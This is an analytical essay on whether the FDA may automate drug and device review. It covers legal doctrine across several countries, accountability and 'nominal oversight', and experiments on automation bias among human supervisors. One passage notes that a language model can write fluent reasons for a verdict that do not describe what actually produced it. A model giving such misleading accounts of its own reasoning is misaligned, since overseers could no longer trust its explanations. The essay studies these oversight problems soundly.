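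Marks also relies on the disputed approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Kesselheim, one of the advisers who resigned over it, thought the FDA and the drug's maker, Biogen, seemed unusually aligned. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter wrote of the FDA losing credibility. Marks thinks the approval shows what happens when an agency accepts indirect evidence and grows close to the companies it regulates, and he expects simulation to make both problems worse.

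The people who approved aducanumab had full authority and expert advice, so the case is poor evidence that human decision-makers protect patients from weak evidence. It does show one advantage of involving people. The public learned of the dispute because named experts objected, resigned and explained themselves to journalists. If one model had summarised the trials and another had weighed them, there might have been no expert in a position to resign and explain why.

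### Five remedies for the models themselves

Marks mainly recommends that independent boards judge whether a model is credible enough for its intended use. Board members should have no ties to the researchers, the regulators or the products, and communities likely to be affected should have seats. Marks wants the boards to have the power to demand changes to a model and its training data, since they would otherwise be symbolic. They should treat a model as not credible when someone uses it outside the range it was built for.

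He also wants the FDA to consider harms beyond physical injury to patients and trial participants, including wider effects on public health. The agency should publish an impact assessment for comment before adopting a model, and reject any model with a high potential to compound past injustice. To reduce secrecy, it should build its own models where it can, demand much stronger evidence for proprietary ones, and treat the adoption of a model as a rule that the public can comment on. Developers should disclose where their training data came from and include this information on product labels for doctors and patients. Until there are standard ways to assess credibility, the agency should look for other methods and use models only for questions where those methods are unacceptably dangerous or ineffective.

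The boards might struggle to be independent. Marks would have manufacturers, research institutions and agencies set them up, and many of the people who understand such models have worked for one of the three. His last recommendation could also make patients wait longer for treatments. A sponsor would have to run a three-year conventional trial whenever it was neither dangerous nor ineffective, even if a good simulation could answer the question in a month. Marks accepts this because he puts safety and public health ahead of cost and innovation.

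None of the five remedies requires a person to check each case. They govern which models an agency may use, for what purpose, and how much the public can know. An agency could adopt all of them and still let some outputs take effect automatically, with officials over the loop. Marks criticizes automation, but his proposals would mostly make automation more open and more demanding.

### How much officials can explain

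Defenders of automation reply that human review is also opaque. At a page a minute, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read a 500,000-page application. The official who signs the approval has read a small part and relies on colleagues for the rest. The memo in the file gives reasons, but it can't show whether the decision was made for those reasons or because of a deadline.

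A model has some advantages here. An agency can run it again with one fact changed, such as two fewer deaths in the treatment group, and see whether the verdict changes. It can't do this with an official who already knows the first answer. Marks reports Engstrom and Ho's argument that replacing unpredictable individual judgement with an algorithmic rule might sometimes make an agency more transparent. The law may even favour disclosing models more than it favours disclosing officials' discussions. In 2006 a federal court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold a pollution model as part of its private deliberations.

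Agencies can also refuse to buy software they can't inspect. According to Marks, a company that supplied search software to the US Patent and Trademark Office said it lost its contract after disagreements over full transparency.

Published code is less helpful for large language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that mean little to a reader. Test results are more useful, especially if outsiders choose the tests. Citron suggested having independent experts write hypothetical cases for an agency's software. To test a model that reviews drugs, they might give it the file of a product that later proved dangerous, with the name disguised, and see what it concludes. The public would learn more about the model's reliability from such tests than it learns about an official's from the average memo, but the results wouldn't explain a particular approval. A language model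 can write fluent reasons for its verdict, but those reasons may not describe what produced it.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that agencies do not always have to explain every output in full. He focuses on perceived legitimacy, which is whether the people subject to a decision accept that someone had the right to make it. Accuracy does not guarantee this, he argues, because a correct decision without intelligible reasons looks arbitrary to the person it affects. Instead of fully explaining every output, an agency could publish stable principles for the system, send a short letter of reasons when the stakes are high, and offer an impartial second review with deadlines and real remedies.

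In drug review, an appeals system would catch wrongful refusals but miss wrongful approvals, the errors that thalidomide made people fear. A company that the FDA turns down has good reason to appeal, and the 1962 law already entitles it to the offer of a hearing. No company appeals an approval, and the patients whom a bad drug will injure usually don't know yet that they will be injured.

Abiri also warns of what he calls legitimacy-washing, in which organisations adopt the forms of legality without accepting any constraint. He cites research in China which found that orderly legal procedure made people more accepting even of online censorship, despite the absence of independent courts or guaranteed rights. People may therefore accept an automated agency that has done little to deserve their acceptance.

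### Answering for the system

Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms to measuring instruments such as rulers. Officials choose the instrument and remain in charge of what they do with it. Marks answers that using a ruler cannot give its manufacturer decision-making authority, while an agency that uses a model might well give some to the company that built it. The comparison with a ruler seems reasonable for software that traces a reported death back to a patient record, but it fails for software that decides how many deaths are acceptable.

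A stronger form of the reply doesn't need the comparison. Officials choose a model, test it on old applications, decide what error rate to accept, and can withdraw it. They can explain these choices, and Congress can question them about each one. If the model then approves a drug that damages patients' livers, the officials can show what they knew about its errors and why they thought the risk worth taking. This is real accountability for the system, and it is probably enough for some automated steps. But it may not explain a particular decision, so a family that asks why this drug was approved may be told only that the model is right 98 percent of the time.

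Agencies are therefore tempted to put a person back at the end to sign each output, but that person then takes the blame for failures without having had much control. Suppose a model assesses 40 devices a day and one official must approve every assessment in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 12 minutes for each device, with no breaks. If one of the devices injures somebody, investigators will find the official's name on the approval, but they will have more trouble finding out who bought the model, set the quota or decided that one official was enough.

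Engin and colleagues use the term "nominal oversight" for cases where a person formally reviews the output but lacks the capacity or authority to contest it. They expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because an official who disagrees with a system that is nearly always right will find it hard to justify the delay. They regard habitual deference of this kind as delegation, even if it is called oversight.

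An official who has agreed with the model a thousand times in a row may have studied every file or none, so the record won't show whether supervision is real. The sixty-day clock created the same difficulty after 1938. An agency could test officials by slipping in files with planted mistakes. For supervision to be real, it would also have to give them enough time, access to the underlying evidence, and the freedom to refuse without damaging their careers. If it can't or won't provide these, it would be more honest to remove the official's signature and hold the managers responsible.

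### What the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person should do. They cite a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight or involvement. In their view, policymakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something, add a human who is supposedly good at it, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. In practice the combination has problems of its own. The three take no collective position on whether to delegate decisions to machines.

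They distinguish nine roles that a person might play. Applied to drug and device review, the roles come out roughly like this:

| Role | What the person does | Does the review need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias and decisions that ignore unusual circumstances | Yes, though audits can do part of the work |
| Resilience | Stops the system or takes over when it fails | Yes, but without seeing every case |
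| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Yes, above all when weighing benefit against risk |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the people affected | Hardly for companies, more for patients |
| Accountability | Bears blame or liability | Yes, if the person also has control |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has taken care, or represents human values | Not by itself |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Sometimes, before a risky approval |
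| "Warm body" | Keeps a job in human hands | Not for the sake of safety |
| Interface | Helps users deal with the system | Useful when sponsors have questions |

One person can't always play several of these roles at once. An official under orders to clear a backlog will do little to slow decisions down, and one whose job is to explain the model's verdicts to sponsors may become reluctant to overturn them.

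Dignity matters less here than in most debates about automated government. A disabled person whose home care depends on an algorithm has a strong claim to be heard by a person. A drug company has no feelings to respect, and Marks notes that courts have not treated FDA decisions as threats to fundamental rights. A patient with a fatal disease, however, may want to tell the decision-maker that a serious risk of side effects is worth taking. A model could include that testimony in its summary, but the patient might reasonably feel that nobody had heard it.

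The best reasons for having a person examine individual applications are to correct errors and to justify decisions, and these reasons are much stronger for unusual products than for routine ones. Officials can provide resilience and much of the accountability by supervising the system as a whole, provided they can detect problems quickly, which is hard in drug safety.

### What better systems could change

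In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) separates critics' older worries about government technology, such as error, bias, gaming and dependence on suppliers, from those more particular to AI, such as opacity and the inability to give democratic reasons. The older worries are mostly practical. Agencies can measure errors and bias, test for gaming, hire people who understand the software, and refuse contracts that forbid inspection. They can also put a model's thresholds out for public comment, which would answer much of Citron's objection about participation. If Arkansas had done these things, its officials would have been able to explain much more in court.

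Opacity is partly a technical problem. Researchers may develop models whose stated reasons reliably match what produced the output, and an agency can already use simpler models for some steps. With such a model, an official could give the true grounds for an individual approval without having made the decision. The only part of the responsibility gap left would be who takes the consequences, which legislation can settle.

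The authority to choose how much harm a patient should risk has to come from the public, through people it can remove, however much the software improves. Congress might grant that authority for routine products, such as generic drugs, by setting an acceptable risk for a tested model to apply and naming an official who answers for the results. Engin and colleagues would still object in cases Congress could not have foreseen. Aducanumab is a good example, because Congress had no way to settle that dispute before the trial results arrived, and someone had to make the judgement then and defend it afterwards.

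## What statutes and courts allow agencies to automate

Congress has not expressly allowed or forbidden the Secretary of Health and Human Services to delegate drug approvals to a computer program. If the FDA wanted a program to approve drugs by itself, its lawyers would have to rely on general doctrines that judges developed with human officials in mind. Australia, Germany and Canada have rules written for automated decisions, though these rules differ a lot.

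### Passing on the power to decide

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's officials. Courts apply this test leniently. As Marks notes, the Supreme Court has not struck down a delegation, however broad, in nearly a century. He saw signs in 2022 that a few justices wanted to revive the doctrine, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court kept the test and upheld a telephone subsidy scheme 6–3. The drug statute, which requires the FDA to refuse drugs that are not shown to be safe and effective, should pass easily.

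Coglianese and Lehr think delegating authority to a machine would also pass the intelligible principle test. Every machine-learning algorithm has an objective function, a mathematical statement of what the software is built to maximise or minimise, and they argue that this function can serve as the intelligible principle. Calo and Citron doubt that an objective function "bears the slightest resemblance" to one.

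The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the doctrine limits the authority Congress gives the agency, and that authority is the same whether or not the FDA uses a machine. The objective-function argument also fits large language models badly, because developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, which has nothing to do with whether a drug is safe.

A more serious obstacle is the law on subdelegation, which governs how an agency may pass its power to others. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state commissions make some of its decisions. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, presumed that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court similarly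 accepted that a private company could work out how much money the subsidy fund needed, because the agency kept the final say.

A computer program is neither a subordinate nor an outside body. If one accepts Coglianese and Lehr's comparison of algorithms with measuring instruments, the program's output is the act of the official who chose to use it. This is plausible for a program that the FDA has built, tested and can switch off. Marks's concern that a model may transfer power to the company that made it is stronger if the company can change the model without notice and keeps its workings secret. In either case, using a program only for advice is legally much safer than letting its output take effect unchecked.

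Marks's kratom example shows how a model's advice can end up replacing staff's own judgement. Before recommending legal controls on a substance, the department must analyse eight factors listed in the Controlled Substances Act. FDA scientists have written that doing the whole analysis by hand for every substance would cost too much because so many need review. They also say that experts check the model's predictions. But Marks argues that, to the extent that staff rely on the model instead of analysing the eight factors, it replaces the judgement that Congress required of them.

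### Reasons that a court can check

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), courts may set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Two Supreme Court cases largely define what an agency must do to avoid this. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) established that a court must judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't defend it later on different grounds. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court rejected the repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had decided that automatic belts would do little good but had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

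Under the resulting test, agencies must "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation", as Orbea and Froude put it on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Suppose the FDA refuses to approve a drug because a model gave it a score of 0.31, and nobody can explain what the score reflects. The agency would probably lose in court, even if the score was a good predictor, because the judges would have no reasoning to uphold.

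Judges already examine simpler models in this way. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a general model of how gases spread through air. The agency had applied it to a chemical used to make polyurethane, and the court found no rational relationship between the model and how that chemical behaves. If the FDA relied on an AI model to review products, it would likewise need evidence that the model suits the kind of product under review.

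Language models raise a different problem, because they can produce satisfactory-looking explanations on demand. The Yale blog's symposium on AI and the APA deals largely with this problem. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, Dooling and Ascher expect AI to play a growing part in agency decisions. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis find it understandable that many people assume AI will help to explain decisions as well as shape them, because the APA forces policymakers to write out their reasoning, which can take a lot of time. Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that greater efficiency may come with less transparency. They add that nothing in the APA stops agencies from using computational tools to gather and synthesise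 material, or even to recommend policies.

Dooling argues for a stricter limit in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She says that officials with a legal duty to give reasons breach it if they let anyone outside the agency write those reasons, and she counts AI systems as outsiders. Her argument rests on the link between writing and thinking. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify on paper a view that had seemed right. An official who edits a machine's draft may never discover such a problem, because it is tempting to accept the draft's framing.

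Dooling thinks people use the phrase "human in the loop" to calm objections when a proposed use of AI involves value judgements. Her main example is a slide deck in which DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed deleting half of all federal regulations with 7 percent of the usual human involvement. Lawyers would still be in the loop, spending 30 minutes on each rule. Dooling thinks anyone who knows a little about rulemaking will see that this is absurd.

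Dooling's position goes further than *Chenery* and *State Farm*, under which a court looks at the reasons the agency gave and not at who drafted them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he reached a decision, and later courts have generally allowed such questioning only where there are strong signs of bad faith. A judge can therefore see whether the written reasons are coherent, but will seldom learn whether they produced the decision. Dooling also writes about rulemaking, where nearly every step involves a choice of values. In drug review, her rule seems too strict for a summary of trial results, which an official can check against the data, but it is much more persuasive for the explanation of why the benefits outweigh the risks.

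In 2007, Congress added a requirement for drugs that seems to assume human reviewers. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a package of review documents that includes a summary of each discipline's conclusions, any disagreements within the team and how they were resolved, and the names of staff who took part and consent to be named. An agency could publish a model's output in the same package. But if one model did the whole review, the record of disagreements within the team would mean little, and no director would have written the decision document that the law also requires.

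These duties mostly help companies whose drugs the FDA has refused, since they can appeal to a federal court. Approvals are much harder to challenge. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a suit by doctors who opposed the agency's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone, because those decisions had not injured them. If a machine approved a drug for poor reasons, a court might never review them.

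### When a model counts as a rule

An agency that adopts a model may also have to consult the public first. The APA requires agencies to publish a proposed "legislative" rule, take comments and respond to them. The FDA often avoids this by issuing officially nonbinding guidance. Since 1997 it has had to invite comments on its major guidance, but it does not have to answer them.

Whether adopting a model counts as making a rule depends partly on how much freedom it leaves officials. In *McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas* (1988), which Marks discusses, the Environmental Protection Agency said it could ignore its model's predictions about toxic substances and treated them as one factor among several. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded, because in the same document the agency had called the model the approach that "will be used", which the court thought showed "the rigor of a rule, not the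 pliancy of a policy".

If courts applied this reasoning to AI review, the FDA would find it hard to avoid public comment just by keeping an official at the end of the process, because the court looked at how the agency had described and used its model. A program that approved generic drugs without anyone checking its decisions would bind the agency even more clearly. Marks thinks the argument is far from certain to win, since courts find it notoriously hard to distinguish rules from guidance. Some have declined to find a legislative rule even where the agency had little or no discretion left.

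Public comment would slow adoption. Marks welcomes this, because he thinks an agency should not rush to replace clinical trials with models. He also accepts the common criticism that rich companies are best placed to understand a technical proposal and use the comment process to shape it in their favour.

### After *Chevron*

From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's experience.

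The change matters most for novel legal theories. If the FDA claimed that the Secretary's power to delegate extends to software, a court would no longer have to accept the claim just because it was reasonable. A challenger could cite the drug statute's phrase about what qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude, which a judge might read as requiring human experts to have drawn the conclusion. The FDA could answer that Congress was describing the quality of the evidence, not who must read it.

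Judges would also decide whether a simulated trial counts as one of the "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the statute requires. The FDA has clearer legal authority to accept computer models in place of animal tests, because in 2022 Congress expressly added them to the nonclinical tests that a company may use before human trials.

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review agencies' factual findings and policy decisions. The Court acknowledged that the APA requires judges to defer to agencies on both, and that Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion. A finding that a particular drug damages the liver would get the same deference as before. A decision to use a model for ordinary fact-finding would too, provided the agency could explain it.

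### Laws that let a computer decide

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an administrative act to be fully automated only if a legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the facts are settled, and a margin of assessment when the law leaves it to judge whether a vague legal condition is met.

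A fee fixed by a table would qualify if a law permitted it. An approval that depends on weighing a new drug's benefits against its risks probably would not, although German courts recognise a margin of assessment only in limited fields. The section would cover only part of medical regulation. Companies apply for most innovative drugs through the European Medicines Agency, and the European Commission decides whether to approve them. Private certification companies called notified bodies assess medical devices above the lowest risk class, and EU law requires them to employ the people who make the final decision.

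Australia went much further. Section 7C of its Therapeutic Goods Act lets the Secretary of the health department arrange for computer programs, under the Secretary's control, to make decisions under the Act. The law treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own. The Act covers both medicines and devices, and the section is not limited to simple or low-risk products. Australia uses automation to list low-risk medicines, but the wording seems to allow a program to approve a new cancer drug as well. The Secretary would still be bound by the Act's standards for approval, and "control" presumably requires some involvement beyond buying the software.

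*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why such a provision is useful. An Australian tax officer entered details into a template, which produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, from a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich. He paid, and the office later claimed more interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the extra interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, or people would be unable to rely on messages generated by an agency's computers.

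On the majority's view, an automated approval that no statute authorizes might not be a decision at all, so a company that relied on one to build a factory could later learn that it had never had an approval. Section 7C removes this risk by deeming the output to be the Secretary's decision. The ruling does not bind American courts, but an American agency that let software issue approvals under a statute written for officials would be open to the same argument.

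Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board, requires departments to score each system on a four-level scale, based on its likely effects on interests such as health, rights and economic well-being, and how easily those effects could be reversed. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official. A program that checked whether a drug application was complete might be at a lower level, while one that approved new drugs would almost certainly be at a higher one. Because the directive is government policy, not a statute, the Treasury Board can change it without Parliament's approval.

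### Rules that protect individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the best-known legal limit on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

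The EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay loans, and banks then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

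The GDPR protects living people and their personal data, so this rule does not cover a company applying for drug approval, even though the official reviewing the application might draw strongly on a model's assessment. An application does contain data about trial participants, which the regulator must handle lawfully, but the decision to approve a drug is about the product. Patients who later take the drug, or never get it, are affected by the decision without being its subject. American constitutional law gives patients little more protection. Marks notes that in 2007 the D.C. Circuit found no fundamental right for terminally ill patients to obtain experimental drugs.

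Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims instead to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm each result before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not require this confirmation for other high-risk systems, so a person on the loop could apparently satisfy the article in those cases.

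An AI system that reviews drug applications is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and decisions about individuals' access to public benefits. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

Even where Article 14 applies, it is hard to say what would satisfy it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical testing. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff have been trained. Testing whether those staff actually catch bad outputs takes expensive studies, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Without concrete standards, they warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body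 in the Loop* (2025) similarly criticizes Article 14 for presuming almost superhuman abilities in the people who oversee these systems.

### The White House's rules for agencies

The US government's own rules come closer to covering drug review. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's version. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include human health and safety, and some of the others expressly belong to "an individual or entity", so an application isn't exempt just because it comes from a company.

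For high-impact uses, OMB requires agencies to test the system before deployment, have someone who did not help develop the system review an impact assessment, train its operators and monitor the results. A named person must sign to accept the risk. Agencies that cannot see a vendor's code must test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries. Human oversight must be "suitable" for the use, but OMB does not require a person to approve every output. It gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once, for which approval would be impracticable.

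An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt if the officer approves them, though the agency must still follow the requirements where practicable. The right to a timely human review and an appeal belongs to "individuals", so a company would have to rely on the drug statute's hearing and appeal provisions.

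Much depends on when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Writing as director of the government's personnel office, Kupor (2026) gave the most detailed answer so far in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He looks at what actually justifies the decision. An AI summary is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the underlying documents and reaches an independent conclusion, but AI output is one if officials merely ratify it, even though a person formally approved the result.

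Kupor's memo covers only hiring and does not bind the FDA, but the same test would work well for drug review. An AI summary system would be high-impact if a reviewer copied the summary's conclusion into the review, but not if the reviewer used the summary to find the liver data and then analysed them. The test is hard to enforce because agencies classify their own systems and have an incentive to report that their officials think independently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*) that agencies have often treated a tool as not high-impact because it does not directly make the decision, even though it can strongly affect the outcome.

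OMB still uses these rules as its reference point for newer technology. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), it tells agencies to check free, open-source language models against them before use. But a later administration can replace a memorandum as easily as this one did, and a company or patient generally can't sue to enforce it.

### What each text means for drugs and devices

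| Text | Permits | Requires | Leaves open for drug and device review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug and device statutes | Delegation of the Secretary's power to officials | Proof that meets the standard for the type of product | Whether a program can hold delegated power |
| APA, with *Chenery* and *State Farm* | Models that find facts or recommend decisions | Reasons given at the time and connected to the evidence | Whether a program may write those reasons |
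| OMB's 2025 memorandum | High-impact AI, with waivers and pilots | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and suitable oversight | How much oversight is suitable |
| Germany, section 35a | Full automation where another law allows it | No discretion and no margin of assessment | Whether any step in approving a drug is mechanical enough |
| Australia, section 7C | Decisions by computer program on medicines and devices | The Secretary's control of the program | What control involves, and which products are suitable |
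| GDPR, Article 22, with SCHUFA | Automated decisions about people, under exceptions | Safeguards for the person concerned | Nearly everything, since product applications fall outside it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI that people can oversee | Ability to understand, override and stop it | Probably all of it, since the high-risk list does not name product review |
| Canada's directive | Full automation at the two lower impact levels | A human final decision at the two higher levels | Which level each step of a review belongs to |

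## Experiments on how well people supervise algorithms

Laws that call for human oversight generally assume that a person checking a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly with machines far simpler than today's language models. A supervisor can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overturning a correct one, and an experiment must count both failures to show whether supervision helps.

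### Students in a flight simulator

The classic experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine when they should have relied on their own judgement or other evidence, come from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

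Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid failed to notice an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it failed to notice 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map would have shown the error. They guessed that the aid was a little over 81 percent reliable when it was 94 percent reliable on each count, so blind faith doesn't explain their mistakes.

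Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the gap as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. The comparison with the aid itself, which was right about 88 events, is more worrying. Students using it responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events it got wrong, but they got about 5 of the other 88 wrong. They therefore scored almost exactly what the aid would have scored if its instructions had taken effect automatically.

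Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a co-pilot made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students that they must check every one. Explaining automation bias did help, as students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment did not test two people reviewing independently. It still suggests that a second signature adds little if the second person is busy with something else.

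Professional pilots have more at stake than students. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of what they checked.

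### Predicting defaults and missed court dates

Later experiments replaced the cockpit alarm with a statistical model. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 1,156 online participants to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In another part of the study, 732 participants predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases, and Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome. For example, predicting a 70 percent chance of default for a borrower who did default would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

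| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, then saw the prediction and judged again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown the prediction, then told the real outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting a model's predictions to people on two tasks. The model made people's predictions more accurate, but no more accurate than its own. Participants could not tell when the model was reliable. They relied on it more when it was more accurate in only one of the ten combinations of task and presentation. In three they relied on it less when it was more accurate, and in the other six there was no clear relation. Listing the facts behind each prediction did not make participants more accurate.

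Green and Chen's participants had hardly any information that the model lacked. They saw the same seven facts about borrowers as the model did, and the model's five facts about defendants plus race and gender. An official reading a drug application, by contrast, might know about a similar drug that failed, or notice that a table contradicts the text. So the experiment is good evidence that people are poor at second-guessing a model on its own data, but it can't show what they would do with better data.

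### A faulty score on a child-welfare hotline

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have better data. They decide which calls to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the software should have shown for 11,802 calls.

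Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. The county opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other visited families. Staff were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of calls that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake.

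De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the software was introduced. Such staff could also notice the fault because it often made a family's history look blank when the records showed otherwise. Nobody assigned the faults at random, and the "right" score was only a prediction. Even so, this is the best evidence here that officials can catch a machine's mistakes in real work, and the officials who did so could see the original information.

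Alon-Barkat (2021) found no automation bias in two Dutch experiments, with 605 and 904 participants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the larger experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm.

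Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias. The civil servants didn't follow the advice selectively either, perhaps because they remembered the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had falsely accused many minority families of fraud. For drug review, the comparison with human experts matters most. A signing official may defer to a model, but officials already defer to staff statisticians, and an experiment with no human adviser can't show whether deferring to a model is worse.

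Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. It showed losses on tasks that involved making a decision and had better results on those that involved creating something, such as text.

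### How a supervisor can double the errors

A hypothetical example shows how a careful supervisor can make a good system worse. A system assesses 1,000 files and gets 20 wrong. A supervisor reads every output, catches 6 of the errors, and wrongly overturns 29 of the 980 correct outputs. That leaves 14 errors by the system and adds 29 by the supervisor, so the total rises from 20 to 43. The supervisor accepts 97 percent of the correct outputs, but these outnumber the wrong ones 49 to 1, so wrongly overturning the other 3 percent adds more errors than the supervisor removes.

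The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Where a result is an average over many batches, it includes a fraction.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Supervisor as described | 6 | 29 | 43 |
| Supervisor catches twice as many errors | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| Supervisor catches every error | 20 | 29 | 29 |
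| Colleague blocks 24 of the 29 wrong overrides | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Supervisor sees only 100 selected files, 12 of them wrong | 3.6 | 2.6 | 19 |
| Same 100 files, with twice the detection rate | 7.2 | 2.6 | 15.4 |

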